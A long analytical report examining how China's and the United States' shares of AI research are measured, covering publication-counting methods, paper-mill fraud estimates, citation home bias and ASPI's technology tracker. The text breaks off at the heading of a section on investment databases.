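The type of paper counted affects China's share more than the definition of AI does. In the 2023 AI Index, China led the United States by about 4 to 1 among journal articles from 2021. Among preprints and other repository papers, the United States led with 23.5% to China's 11.9%, according to figures from the same edition reproduced by Beckert and Kroll. A count made up mostly of journal articles will therefore show a much larger Chinese lead than one with many preprints.

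Many AI papers appear first as a preprint and later in a journal or at a conference. ETO dates a paper by its earliest version and Stanford HAI by its latest, so a paper posted to arXiv in November 2023 that appeared at a conference in July 2024 counts towards 2023 in ETO's data and 2024 in Stanford HAI's.

Data for the most recent years are also incomplete. Conference papers made up 34.3% of AI publications in the 2025 edition of the AI Index and 23.8% in the 2026 edition. Stanford HAI says the drop may partly reflect a delay in recording where preprints were eventually published. (The text of the 2026 edition puts journal articles at 62.8% of the total, but its chart shows 124,000 out of 258,000, or 48%.) ETO warns that its two most recent years may be materially incomplete. Hung analysed the data in late 2025 and early 2026 and treats the 2025 figures as provisional, but by ETO's guideline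 the 2024 figures are doubtful too.

Counting rules explain part of the remaining difference. Hung uses fractional counting, while Stanford HAI uses full counting, which makes the totals of close collaborators more similar. This is probably one reason China's lead is 3.0 to 1 in Hung's figures and 2.4 to 1 in the AI Index. The years and the definitions of AI also differ, so it's hard to say how much of the gap comes from counting. When a researcher has posts in both China and the United States, the split under fractional counting depends on how OpenAlex processes that person's affiliations.

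### Which trends are real

China ranks first in total AI papers regardless of the database used. Beckert and Kroll compared OECD.AI's country shares from OpenAlex with those from Scopus and found only slight differences. They also reproduce a Web of Science count by Liu, Shapira and Yue (2021), in which China published more than twice as many AI articles as the United States in 2020.

The date when China overtook the United States is much less certain. Liu, Shapira and Yue date it to 2011, but in Hung's data China caught up in 2005 or 2006. Hung's earlier date probably comes from Chinese-language records that OpenAlex received in those years but later stopped receiving.

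Those records also distort the rest of Hung's series. China's share climbs to 28.7% in 2010, falls to 17.0% in 2015 and rises to 20.6% in 2020. OpenAlex's count of Chinese papers in all fields shows the same rise and fall, so the distortion affects AI research too.

Using a statistical test, Hung found a sudden change of direction in 2012 for China, the European Union and India, and links it to the breakthrough in deep learning and to China's national investment in AI. But China's share was much lower in 2015 than in 2010, which would be odd if a surge had begun in 2012. A simpler explanation is that OpenAlex was losing its supply of Chinese-language records at the time. Because the shares must add up to 100%, a loss of Chinese records raises everyone else's share, so one change in the database can look like a turning point in several countries at once. The recovery in the American share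 from 14.9% in 2010 to 18.5% in 2020 is probably partly an artefact of the same kind.

The growth in China's share after 2016 is much better supported. Stanford HAI reports a steady increase from that year to 2023, and Hung's figures also rise, from 20.6% in 2020 to 29.6% in 2023. OpenAlex had almost no Chinese-language records left by 2016, so the loss of those records can't explain this growth.

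The two sources diverge in 2024, when China's share jumps to 33.1% in Hung's figures but stays at 29.2% in the AI Index if papers with no known country are excluded. Both use OpenAlex, and about two in five papers in the AI Index's 2024 data have no country listed. Until OpenAlex fills in more of those affiliations, nobody can tell from these figures whether China's share grew that year.

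## How far do paper mills inflate national publication counts?

Every count of China's AI papers, whether 18% or 44% of the world total, includes each recorded paper as if it reported real research. Some of those papers come from paper mills, which sell authorship on articles they have faked or thrown together. A mill paper has a title, an abstract, a journal and authors with real employers, so databases file it like any other paper and credit it to the authors' countries. Each mill paper therefore adds one to e in the formula O = cN + e.

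### How a mill gets a paper published

Mills make money by writing quickly. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* that mills use templates and change only the technical terms. Other mills run an existing paper through paraphrasing software to get it past plagiarism checkers. The software replaces standard terms with strange synonyms, such as "arbitrary timberland" for "random forest", a common machine-learning method. That example appears in the title of *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), a study of the problem in one branch of computing.

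The mill then sells places on the author list, often to people who have never worked together. It may charge more for a journal with a high impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite its articles. Some mills send one manuscript to several journals at once and take the first acceptance.

Paper mills can get articles accepted more easily with help from inside the journal. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied PLOS ONE, a large journal that names the editor who handled each article. They identified 45 suspicious editors, most of whom had accepted far more articles than chance would explain that were later retracted or publicly criticized. They made up 0.25% of the journal's editors and handled 1.3% of its articles, but 30.2% of its retracted ones. More than half had also written articles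 that PLOS ONE retracted.

Some mills bribe editors. According to *The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (2025), people working for mills may also impersonate well-known scholars to get onto editorial boards. Mills also use special issues, which journals hand over to guest editors, because one dishonest guest editor can accept dozens of articles.

Richardson and colleagues also tracked a broker called ARDA, whose website lists journals in which it guarantees publication. One of them, a journal about HIV care, published an article on roasting hazelnuts. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. After Scopus dropped several of the listed journals, ARDA removed them from its site and added new ones.

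### Why researchers buy papers

Many employers reward publication whether or not the job involves research. Chinese hospitals have often expected doctors to publish papers to win promotion, including those who treat patients full-time. From 2016 to 2022, India's University Grants Commission required doctoral students to publish a paper before submitting a thesis. Richardson and colleagues cite a 2022–2023 survey of medical residents at large hospitals in southwest China, in which 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, having others write their papers, or writing papers for others. This broad category includes favours between colleagues as well as deals with mills.

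Ivan Oransky, co-founder of the news site Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn papers, calls the paper-mill business "literally organized crime" in Sami's *Behind China's retractions, a paper-mill economy built on incentives*.

Promotion rules affect national publication counts. Many institutions give credit only for articles in journals that Web of Science or Scopus covers, so paper mills target those journals. A fake article that a doctor bought for promotion will very probably reach an international database, while an honest article in a Chinese-language journal may never do so.

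### Estimates of how many papers are fake

There is no good direct estimate for AI. The most widely quoted figure for all fields comes from Adam Day, who runs the London company Clear Skies. Day's software looks for papers whose text closely resembles known mill products. beSpacific's *How big is science's fake-paper problem?* quotes *Nature*'s summary of the results, which puts the share at 1.5–2% of all papers from 2022, rising to 3% in biology and medicine. Day's more recent figure is about one paper in 50, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Is AI the solution to combating soaring cases of scientific publishing fraud?* (2025). These numbers need some caution because the original analysis was unpublished and Day's company sells software for detecting fake papers.

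Scancar and colleagues published a method for detecting paper-mill articles. They trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 cancer papers that journals had retracted as mill products and 2,202 papers they assumed to be genuine. In a test on 6,194 other papers, the model caught 87% of the mill papers and wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine ones. They then ran it on 2.6 million cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024, and it flagged 9.9% of them. It flagged 36% of papers from China, 20% from Iran, 16% from Saudi Arabia and 2% from the United States.

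The Chinese figure may be too high. Scancar and colleagues estimate that around 30% of all the papers their model flagged could be false alarms. Their honest training papers included only 101 from Chinese institutions, all from four elite biology journals, so nobody knows how often the model wrongly flags an ordinary honest paper from a Chinese hospital. They answer that the model doesn't seem biased against China, because Chinese papers made up 90% of the mill papers it missed but only 47% of all the papers in the tests. But the 90% should be compared with the Chinese share of the mill papers in the tests, since the model can only miss a paper that came from a mill. That share must have been about nine in ten, because half of the test papers were controls, mostly from other countries. Chinese papers would therefore make up about 90% of the misses even if the model were equally likely to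 miss mill papers from any country.

The 2% of American papers that the model flagged may be almost all false positives, since it wrongly flagged 4% of genuine papers in a smaller test.

The growth rate of paper mill output is also uncertain. Richardson and colleagues compiled a list of 32,786 suspected mill papers and found that the yearly number doubles every 1.5 years, compared with 3.3 years for retractions and 15 years for all publications. They acknowledge that some of this growth may come from people looking harder for mill papers.

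### Computing and AI journals

*Mapping Academic Integrity* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2025) matched retractions to nearly 42 million Web of Science journal articles from 2000 to 2024. It found 34 retractions per 10,000 papers in electrical engineering and computer science, the highest rate of any broad field, compared with 3.5 in physics. The rate for electrical engineering and computer science reached 163 per 10,000, or 1.6%, in its worst year.

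A few topics account for much of this. Journals have retracted 47% (1,626 of 3,445) of the 2022 papers that Web of Science files under human-computer interaction. Fake peer review was involved in 94% of the topic's retractions. Its subtopic AI-enhanced learning has had about 35% of its papers retracted. The *Journal of Intelligent & Fuzzy Systems*, which covers a branch of AI, had 1,041 retractions in 2025, or 23% of the year's total, according to the blog post *4,500+ Research Papers Were Retracted in 2025* (2026).

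The biggest wave of retractions came from Hindawi, whose titles included computing journals such as *Computational Intelligence and Neuroscience*. After buying Hindawi, the American publisher Wiley retracted more than 11,300 articles and closed 19 journals, according to The Conversation's *Bogus scientific papers are enriching fraudsters and slowing lifesaving medical research*. Many of the articles had come in through special issues.

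*How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) found that authors in China contributed to 28.2% of Hindawi's papers and 86.6% of its retractions. These shares imply that Hindawi retracted about one in ten of its papers with authors in China and about one in 170 of the rest.

Zhou and colleagues left out conference abstracts, although computer scientists publish heavily at conferences. Of the 10,094 papers that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has retracted, nearly all came from conferences and 91.6% had authors in China. Richardson and colleagues found 45 IEEE conferences from 2009 to 2011 with more than a tenth of their papers retracted. China's totals for those years therefore contain many bad conference papers as well as the Chinese-language records that distort its count in OpenAlex.

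Many bad conference papers remain in the published record. Swart and Cabanac, in *Year after year* (2024), found 3,848 conference papers with at least five garbled phrases each, and IEEE had published the most. At one 2022 conference, such papers made up 17% of the proceedings. Retraction Watch's *plague of anomalies in conference proceedings hint at systemic issues* (2023) describes an IEEE paper from India that was presented as a survey of machine learning for lung cancer detection, but many of its references were about epilepsy.

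### What retractions and detectors miss

| Country | Retractions per 10,000 papers | Share of 2025 retractions | Cancer papers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 30.6 | 8.2% | 16% |
| Pakistan | 28.1 | 5.6% | 13% |
| Russia | 24.9 | 8.2% | – |
| China | 23.5 | 40.1% | 36% |
| Iran | 16.7 | – | 20% |
| India | 15.2 | 20.3% | – |
| United States | – | 6.5% | 2% |

The first column comes from *Nature*'s 2023 analysis, as reported in *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions*. The second comes from the blog post on 2025 retractions, and the third from Scancar and colleagues. *The Universal Law of Academic Capital* (2026) reports that China's rate rises to at least 30 once the IEEE conference papers are included.

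These retraction rates depend heavily on how hard publishers look for fraud. Elsevier has retracted 4 of every 10,000 papers, and Hindawi 320. Hindawi probably had a worse problem, but its owner, Wiley, also investigated it more thoroughly than most publishers investigate themselves. Scancar and colleagues' model flagged 39,753 of Elsevier's cancer papers, while Elsevier has retracted 6,520 papers in all fields since 1997. Even if a third of the flags are wrong, the remaining papers would be about four times as many as Elsevier has retracted.

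Retraction is also slow, with a median delay of about 16 months at Hindawi and more than four years at PLOS, the publisher of PLOS ONE. Retraction figures for recent AI papers will therefore keep rising for years.

Retraction databases also have coverage gaps. *Geographical Disparities in Research Misconduct* counts 17,541 Chinese retractions from 1996 to 2023, while RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report* lists 56,951. Oppenlaender's rate for the publisher IOS Press seems to be wrong for a similar reason. It relies on a Dimensions count of 4,032 IOS Press journal articles since 1997, but Scancar and colleagues found 10,302 IOS Press papers on cancer alone.

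National retraction totals also depend on how internationally co-authored papers are counted. Of the 3,251 retractions with an American author in Oppenlaender's data, 564 also had a Chinese author. If each retraction counts only towards the first country listed, the American total falls by almost half.

Each method of detection has blind spots:

- **Odd phrases.** Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, built a tool that searches 130 million publications every week for garbled terms, as Cabanac, in *Problematic Paper Screener*, explains. These phrases come from paraphrasing software, so they don't simply catch people who write poor English. The tool misses mills that write their own text.
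- **Reused images.** Richardson and colleagues found 2,213 papers that shared images with one another, and journals had retracted only 34% of them. This works well in biology, where papers are full of photographs of cells and gels. It will find much less in AI, where a fake paper may contain only charts and tables of made-up results.
- **Peer-review rings.** Investigators can find editors who favour one another's papers only if the journal publishes the editors' names, and many don't.
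- **Citation patterns.** Mills often cite their own products, which leaves a trail, but honest research groups also cite themselves.

### Taking the mill papers out of China's AI count

Stanford HAI's 2026 figures imply about 156,700 AI papers in 2024 whose country is known, of which about 45,800 were Chinese and 18,800 American. Correcting for paper mills means subtracting each country's mill papers from its publication count.

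The low estimate assumes that 1.6% of these papers are fake, which is the retraction rate for computing in the year it was highest. It assigns 65% of the fakes to China and 7% to the United States, the same shares as in Oppenlaender's data on retractions. The high estimate uses the rates for cancer research, which are 36% for China, 2% for the United States and about 4.5% for all other countries.

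| | China | United States | Other countries | China's share | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As counted | 45,800 | 18,800 | 92,100 | 29.2% | 2.4 |
| After low estimate | 44,200 | 18,600 | 91,400 | 28.6% | 2.4 |
| After high estimate | 29,300 | 18,400 | 88,000 | 21.6% | 1.6 |

The low estimate hardly changes the comparison. The high one cuts China's share by more than seven percentage points, but China still publishes 1.6 times as many papers as the United States. The two countries would be equal only if about 60% of China's counted AI papers were fake. I don't know of any evidence for a rate that high across a whole field. Even the rate for cancer research is probably too high for AI, since paper mills favour fields where they can reuse a template about a gene or a cell line.

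Subtracting fake papers does not correct the formula's other error, which is that the database misses genuine ones. If OpenAlex holds only 48% of China's genuine AI papers, as the rough estimate from natural-science journals suggested, the 29,300 left after subtracting the high estimate of fakes would represent about 61,000 genuine papers. China's lead would then be 3.3 to 1, larger than the published figure.

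Fake papers could more easily account for China's growth than for its lead. If they had all appeared after 2020, a correction as large as the high estimate would cancel most of the nine-point rise in Hung's figures between 2020 and 2023. Some almost certainly appeared earlier, because the model of Scancar and colleagues was already flagging a rising share of cancer papers long before then. But some of the growth is probably fake. In testimony to the US Congress in April 2026, Retraction Watch attributed part of China's rise in science to real investment and productivity, and part to gaming the metrics.

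### What happens when a database drops a journal

Web of Science and Scopus each drop about a hundred journals a year, though not always for fraud. Richardson and colleagues estimate that about ten times that many journals publish paper mill articles. Scopus later dropped 13 (33%) of the 39 Scopus-indexed journals that ARDA advertised in 2020, compared with 0.5% of all Scopus journals.

Databases usually delist a journal well before its publisher has finished cleaning it up. Clarivate, which owns Web of Science, put *Bioengineered* on hold in 2024 and delisted it in May 2025. The journal's publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted another 119 papers in October 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026).

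When a database delists a journal that published fake papers, the effect on national counts depends on the delisting date. If the database only stops adding new articles, the old fake papers stay in, and a country whose researchers used the journal heavily appears to have a boom followed by a slump. The slump is partly real, since buyers of fake papers move elsewhere, but the count also loses honest articles in the journal. Delisting can also be retroactive. For example, Scopus could decide in 2020 to drop a journal from 2018 onwards, which would change totals that analysts have already published. Two people who download the same country's figures for the same year at different times may then correctly report different numbers.

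When Scopus or Web of Science delists a journal, OpenAlex's counts change little, because OpenAlex doesn't select papers by journal. It marks retracted papers when it has a record of the retraction but keeps them in the database, so analysts have to filter them out themselves.

### China's crackdown and the arrival of chatbots

The Chinese government has reason to fight paper mills because it pays for much of the research and many of the salaries. In 2020 its education and science ministries told universities to stop basing hiring and promotion directly on paper counts and to stop paying cash for papers. The Chinese Academy of Sciences began publishing a list of suspect journals the same year. A later nationwide review required universities to declare all their retractions, according to Enago's *Zooming Into Retractions*. Jining First People's Hospital in Shandong disciplined 35 researchers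 for publication fraud in late 2021, according to Slashdot's summary of a *Nature* analysis. Journals have retracted more than 5% of the hospital's papers from 2014 to 2024. A headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) reports that the crackdown is still growing.

It is hard to tell whether measures against paper mills have worked. The number of flagged cancer papers peaked in 2022 and then fell slightly. Scancar and colleagues suggest that publishers and researchers may be countering the mills, PubMed may not have finished adding recent papers, or mills may have switched to new templates written with AI. China's share of retractions fell from about 60% over 2014–2024 to 40% in 2025, but the end of Hindawi's mass retractions could account for most of that drop.

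Language models make all of these measurements harder. A mill that uses a chatbot doesn't need paraphrasing software, so its papers won't contain phrases like "arbitrary timberland" for "random forest". Kate Travis, Retraction Watch's managing editor, told Congress that publication pressure is producing an "explosion of AI-generated papers".

Honest researchers use the same AI writing tools as paper mills, particularly if they would otherwise struggle to write in English. A detector that looks for machine-written text would probably flag more genuine papers from China than from Britain. Cheap translation could also lead researchers to publish in English-language journals instead of Chinese-language ones, which would raise China's count in Western databases without any increase in research.

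### Mills outside China

One objection to this research is that it makes fraud look like a Chinese problem, when there is good evidence that mills sell to anyone who pays. Richardson and colleagues could identify the authors' countries for 13,288 papers in five journals that ARDA advertised. India supplied 26.4%, Iraq 19.3% and Indonesia 12.2%. Scancar and colleagues cite a Russian mill that sold papers to more than 800 scholars in at least 39 countries. Ethiopia had the highest retraction rate of any country from 2022 to 2024, ahead of Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and China, according to a chemistry news report that Ethiopanorama republished.

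India is the clearest case of inflation among the big producers. According to News Arena India's *Surge in retractions puts India's quality of research under lens* (2026), it accounts for around 5% of global research but about a fifth of the retractions in 2025. When NCSES removed low-quality journals from Scopus, India's publication count fell almost twice as much as China's in percentage terms.

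China publishes so many papers that even a moderate rate of fakery adds thousands to its total, but its lead over the United States is large enough to survive any plausible correction. Countries further down the table are often only a percentage point or two apart, so a claim that India has overtaken Britain or Germany in AI papers is much more likely to depend on mill papers than a claim that China has overtaken the United States.

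## Do citation measures correct the count or add a bias of their own?

A paper count gives the same weight to a fake article that a doctor bought for a promotion and an article that thousands of researchers build on. Analysts usually tell them apart by citations, the references that later papers make to earlier ones. Few honest researchers cite paper-mill articles, though mills cite their own, so a ranking by citations should remove most fakes, along with the honest papers that nobody found useful.

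Counting citations instead of papers narrows China's lead over the United States in AI. According to Stanford HAI, Chinese papers received 20.6% of the world's AI citations in 2024 and American papers 12.6%, a ratio of 1.6 to 1, compared with 2.4 to 1 for the number of papers. Europe, at 19.5%, was almost level with China. But citations correct the count only if researchers cite good work equally often wherever it comes from, and there is a lot of evidence that they don't.

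### How analysts turn citations into a ranking

The simplest measure is the total number of citations to a country's papers. A few heavily cited papers can dominate this total, and older papers have had more time to collect citations.

Percentile measures avoid both problems. The analyst ranks papers from the same year, and usually the same field, by citations, then counts how many of the top 10% came from each country. A paper that barely makes the top 10% counts as much as the most cited paper of the year. Metrics Toolkit's *Citation percentiles and “Highly Cited” labels* describes this measure as the most straightforward indicator of its type.

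A country's count of top-10% papers still depends on how many papers it publishes. If Chinese researchers write 30% of a field's papers and those papers are exactly average, they will also write 30% of the top 10%. A country can therefore have the largest number of highly cited papers without its typical paper being better than anyone else's.

NCSES leaves conference papers out of its highly cited measure because Scopus covers them unevenly and researchers usually cite them less than journal articles. In AI, this would exclude much of the best work. But when NCSES compared computer science results with and without conference papers, the trends for the United States and China changed little.

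### Citations that databases don't record

When a database omits a paper, it also omits the citations in that paper, so gaps in coverage lower citation counts too. Suppose a Chinese paper has 100 citations, 30 from abroad and 70 from China, and half of the Chinese citations come from journals the database doesn't cover. The database would record 65 citations for that paper, but all 100 for an American paper cited 100 times in journals it covers.

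NCSES says that Scopus undercounts both papers and citations for non-English-speaking countries. It also notes that researchers tend to cite work in their own language, so the missing Chinese-language papers are the ones most likely to have cited Chinese research.

The same gap makes Chinese researchers appear to cite one another less than they do. In the example, 70% of the Chinese paper's real citations come from China, but only 54% of the recorded ones do (35 of 65). Better coverage would raise both China's citation total and the share that is domestic, so its effect on a ranking depends on how much domestic citations should count.

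### Measuring home bias

Researchers everywhere cite work from their own country more than its size would predict, a tendency known as home bias. The difficulty is deciding what size would predict. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, imagined citations landing like darts thrown at random. If Chinese researchers write 15% of the world's papers, then about 15% of the citations to any country's work, including China's, should come from China. Home bias is whatever exceeds this:

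home bias = share of a country's citations that come from home − its share of the world's papers

The study covered 3.75 million articles published between 2000 and 2021 in 461 leading English-language journals, and the 202 million citations they received in Web of Science. China received 57.2% of its citations from within the country, and its home bias was 42.3 percentage points. Iran and India followed with 23.2 points each, and the United States had 15.9. China's home bias was 28.5 points for articles from the start of the period and kept rising, while other countries' home bias stayed fairly stable.

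China had the largest home bias in 18 of the 20 fields, with Iran's larger in space science and Brazil's in pharmacology. Allowing for distance and language made little difference. China's home bias in trade, measured in a similar way, was among the lowest of any country, so Qiu and colleagues think the cause lies in how Chinese research works. One possibility is that Chinese researchers cite senior colleagues who may later judge their grants and promotions. The study didn't test this, but it found that in countries with high home bias, home citations are less likely than foreign ones to be on the same topic as the paper they cite.

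Qiu and colleagues then discounted home citations. Their method leaves each country only as many as its share of the world's papers would predict:

adjusted citations = citations × (share from abroad + share of the world's papers)

China: 16.9 million × (0.428 + 0.149) ≈ 9.8 million

United States: 81 million × (0.629 + 0.212) ≈ 68 million

Before the adjustment, China ranked second in citations, ahead of Britain (13.8 million) and Germany (12.2 million). Afterwards it ranked fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. Its rank in citations per paper fell from 14th to 20th.

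This ranking pools 22 years of research. China's share of articles in these journals rose from 1.1% to 25.8% over the period, so most of its papers are recent and have had little time to be cited. China's fourth place reflects the total built up since 2000 and is a poor guide to how it ranked in 2021.

### Do foreign researchers cite Chinese work too little?

A high share of home citations may mean that Chinese researchers cite each other too much or that foreigners cite them too little. In the second case, discounting home citations penalises China twice, because China first misses out on foreign citations and then loses credit for the home citations it has.

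Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay had already tested this in chemistry in *Who stands on the shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (2025). They started with 751 of the world's most productive chemists outside the United States, 156 of them in China. They matched 6,905 papers by the chemists in China with 9,287 by the chemists elsewhere. The matched papers came from the same journal and year and had similar numbers of citations from outside the United States.

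They then used PubMed's related-articles tool to list the American papers that might have cited each one. American papers on the same topic cited the average paper in the sample 3.2% of the time. A Chinese paper's chance of being cited was 0.9 percentage points, or 28%, lower.

The gap was about half as large for chemists in China who had trained in the United States. Researchers with Chinese names who worked outside China had no similar gap, so prejudice against Chinese people is an unlikely explanation. None of the other leading chemistry countries that the study tested had a significant gap, and China's did not shrink over time. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2022) concluded in an earlier version of the study, *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, that missing foreign citations explain at least part of China's home bias.

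If every foreign country under-cited Chinese papers by 28%, as American chemists do, restoring the missing citations would raise China's adjusted total from 9.8 million to about 13 million. Germany had 12.2 million even before the discount, so China would rank third or better. The assumption favors China, since the 28% comes from one field and one citing country, but the calculation shows that China's fall to fourth place depends on who is responsible for the imbalance.

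Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, found a similar pattern well beyond chemistry in 39 million OpenAlex publications from 2000 to 2022. Their model predicts how often papers from one city will cite papers from another, based on how much each city publishes, the distance between them and how often researchers cite the second city's work overall. They treat any difference between predicted and actual citations as one country's preference for another.

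Most countries favoured their own research and work from the United States. Other countries' preference for Chinese work rose over the period but stayed negative. Chinese papers cited American papers far more often than American papers cited Chinese ones. Wu and colleagues accept that factors outside their model may explain some of these differences, so the results don't prove that foreign researchers are unfair.

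### Is China's home bias growing or shrinking?

Deng, Ma and Liu (August 2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, reached almost the opposite conclusion from *Paper tiger?*. They used about 45 million Web of Science publications from 1980 to 2025. To see how often Chinese papers would cite other Chinese papers if nationality made no difference, they randomly rewired the citations between papers ten times. Each paper kept its number of references and citations, and the publication years of the citing and cited papers stayed the same.

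More than half of the citations to Chinese papers come from China, and the share is still rising. The random networks show a similar rise, because there are more Chinese papers to do the citing. Deng and colleagues divided the real share by the random one. China's ratio has stayed above 1, so some home bias remains, but the ratio has been falling for about 15 years and is fairly low compared with those of the United States, Britain, Germany and India.

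One reason for the disagreement is arithmetic. Qiu and colleagues subtract the expected share from the real one, while Deng and colleagues divide. The two methods rank countries differently even on the same data, as the figures from *Paper tiger?* show:

| Country | Citations from home | Share of world's papers (implied) | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.2% | 14.9% | 42.3 points | 3.8 |
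| United States | 37.1% | 21.2% | 15.9 points | 1.8 |
| India | 26.8% | 3.6% | 23.2 points | 7.4 |
| Iran | 24.8% | 1.6% | 23.2 points | about 15 |

Subtracting a country's share of the world's papers from its home citation share puts China far ahead, but dividing the home citation share by the paper share puts it well behind India and Iran. The two methods can also give opposite trends for a growing country. If a country's share of the world's papers rises from 5% to 25% and its home citation share rises from 30% to 60%, the difference grows from 25 points to 35, while the ratio falls from 6 to 2.4. A country with a quarter of the world's papers can't have a ratio above 4, however much its researchers favour one another. China's ratio has therefore fallen partly because of its growth, the effect that Deng and colleagues set out to remove.

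Arithmetic doesn't explain why they find a lower ratio for China than for the United States, since China's ratio in the table is twice as high. Timing may explain some of the difference, because most Chinese papers are recent and the later papers that could cite them include a much larger Chinese share than the 22-year average of 14.9%. Keeping publication years fixed allows for this. But Qiu and colleagues still found a large Chinese home bias when they split their data into four periods, so timing probably isn't the whole explanation. The two studies also credit joint papers differently, and only Qiu and colleagues limited the cited papers to leading journals.

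Deng and colleagues also point out that researchers in a country that leads a field will cite a lot of domestic work because it is the best available. Their method doesn't control for field, so some of the home bias that remains may be justified. They say the earlier study excluded home citations, but it only discounted them. Two of the three authors work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a Chinese state programme helped fund the study, but China's main science foundation also supported *Paper tiger?*.

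### What home bias does to the AI figures

None of these studies is about AI, and all rely mainly on journal articles, while AI researchers publish much of their best-known work at conferences and on arXiv. Qiu and colleagues found that China had the largest home bias in 18 fields, including computer science. Researchers in China also wrote 42.5% of the articles in leading computer science journals in 2021, up from 2.4% in 2000, so the country's size would predict a high home share.

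The discount can be applied roughly to the AI citation shares. Among AI papers with a known country, China wrote 29.2% and the United States 12.0%. If each country gets the same share of its citations from home in AI as in science as a whole, then:

China: 20.6% × (0.428 + 0.292) ≈ 14.8%

United States: 12.6% × (0.629 + 0.120) ≈ 9.4%

The discount hardly changes China's lead, which falls from 1.6 to 1 to just under that. It takes less from China here than in the all-science ranking because China writes a larger share of AI papers and can expect more home citations. For the same reason, the real share of citations to Chinese AI papers that come from China is probably above 57%, which would shrink the lead. If that share were above about 83%, the United States would be ahead.

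The chemistry result would push the other way if American AI researchers also overlook Chinese papers. That test would be difficult to repeat for AI because it depended on PubMed's related-articles tool, and PubMed covers medicine, biology and most chemistry journals but little computer science. AI researchers may also be better at finding foreign work, because so much of it is free to read in English on arXiv. The broader study by Wu and colleagues found the same under-citing of China across disciplines, but only in journal articles.

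### The 100 most-cited AI papers

Stanford HAI also lists the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, using OpenAlex and full counting.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| China | 33 | 34 | 34 | 41 |

The United States still leads on this measure, but its lead has shrunk from 31 papers to five. The list has only 100 papers, out of about 258,000 in 2024, so luck affects the counts. If the list were a random draw from a larger pool of strong papers, a count of around 40 would typically vary by about five either way. The American fall of 18 papers is too large to attribute to luck, but China's gain of seven between 2023 and 2024 could be mostly chance.

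Joint papers may also explain some of China's gain. The ten places Stanford HAI shows had a combined 119 credits in 2023 and 155 in 2024, so the 2024 list must contain many more international papers. Australia went from two papers to 14 over the same period. The American count fell, even though more joint papers should have raised it too under full counting.

Stanford HAI counts Hong Kong separately from China, and Hong Kong had 15 papers on the 2024 list. Some will have had mainland co-authors and so already be counted among China's 41. If six or more did not, China and Hong Kong together would be ahead of the United States.

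The 2024 papers have also had little time to collect citations, so the list may change. Companies had 19 papers on it in 2022 and six in 2024, although they now make almost all notable models. Some of the American decline may therefore reflect American companies publishing less of their best research, which a citation measure can't distinguish from doing less of it.

### ASPI's technology tracker

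The best-known ranking based on highly cited papers is the Critical Technology Tracker of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank. According to its *Methodology* (2024), ASPI takes journal and conference papers from Web of Science, sorts them into technologies and keeps the 10% with the most citations in each year. It uses fractional counting and splits each author's credit among the institutions the author lists. It also reports each country's H-index, the largest number h for which the country has h papers with at least h citations each.

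ASPI also rates "technology monopoly risk". A technology is high-risk if the leading country has at least three times as much highly cited research as the next country and at least eight of the world's top ten institutions. For medium risk, the thresholds are twice as much research and five institutions.

In ASPI's first tracker (2023), China led in 37 of 44 technologies. A later version covered earlier years, and Jerry Coughter, writing for the American nonprofit SSTI, reports that the United States led in 60 of 64 technologies in 2003–2007 and China in 57 in 2019–2023. By the 2026 update, in The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker*, China led in 69 of 74 and had just passed the United States in natural language processing. Machine learning had also become a high-risk technology.

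Marina Zhang argued in *Chinese tech dominance more myth than reality* (2023) that citation rankings don't accurately measure research quality. She said ASPI treats self-citations as legitimate, which gives large organisations an advantage. The criticism also applies to countries. Deng and colleagues report that Japan's science-policy institute, NISTEP, found that 62% of citations to China's top-10% papers came from China, while 24% of citations to American top-10% papers came from the United States. ASPI doesn't mention any discount for domestic citations in its published method.

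ASPI acknowledges that defining quality by citations has limitations, but says that analysing 6.8 million papers requires some concessions. Its main defence, in The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (2025), is that critics expect too much of the tracker, which measures research performance and not a country's overall strength in a technology. ASPI also argues that research performance shows where a country is heading. After the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised investors with a cheap and capable AI model in January 2025, The Strategist's *Could’ve seen it coming* argued that the tracker had already shown China's strength in AI.

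One success is weak evidence for this, because a tracker that puts China ahead in most technologies will look right whenever a Chinese company does well. The defence also doesn't address home citations, which affect how well the tracker measures research itself.

The discount in *Paper tiger?*, which cuts China's citations by 42% and American ones by 16%, gives a rough idea of how much home citations could matter. If it cut their counts of highly cited papers by the same proportions, a Chinese lead of 3 to 1 over the United States would shrink to about 2 to 1. China would still be first, but a technology that only just qualified as high-risk would drop to medium. Narrow leads are less secure. The United States was only slightly ahead in natural language processing before it lost the lead, and a difference that small could easily depend on how ASPI treats home citations.

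## How much AI funding outside the United States do investment databases miss?

China's lead over the United States is smaller when measured by citations, and the United States leads in investment. Stanford HAI put private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. Researchers can find the papers a catalogue lacks by comparing it with another catalogue or a library. It is harder to find out what Crunchbase, PitchBook and Quid miss, because a funding round may leave no public trace.

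### How a funding round gets into a database

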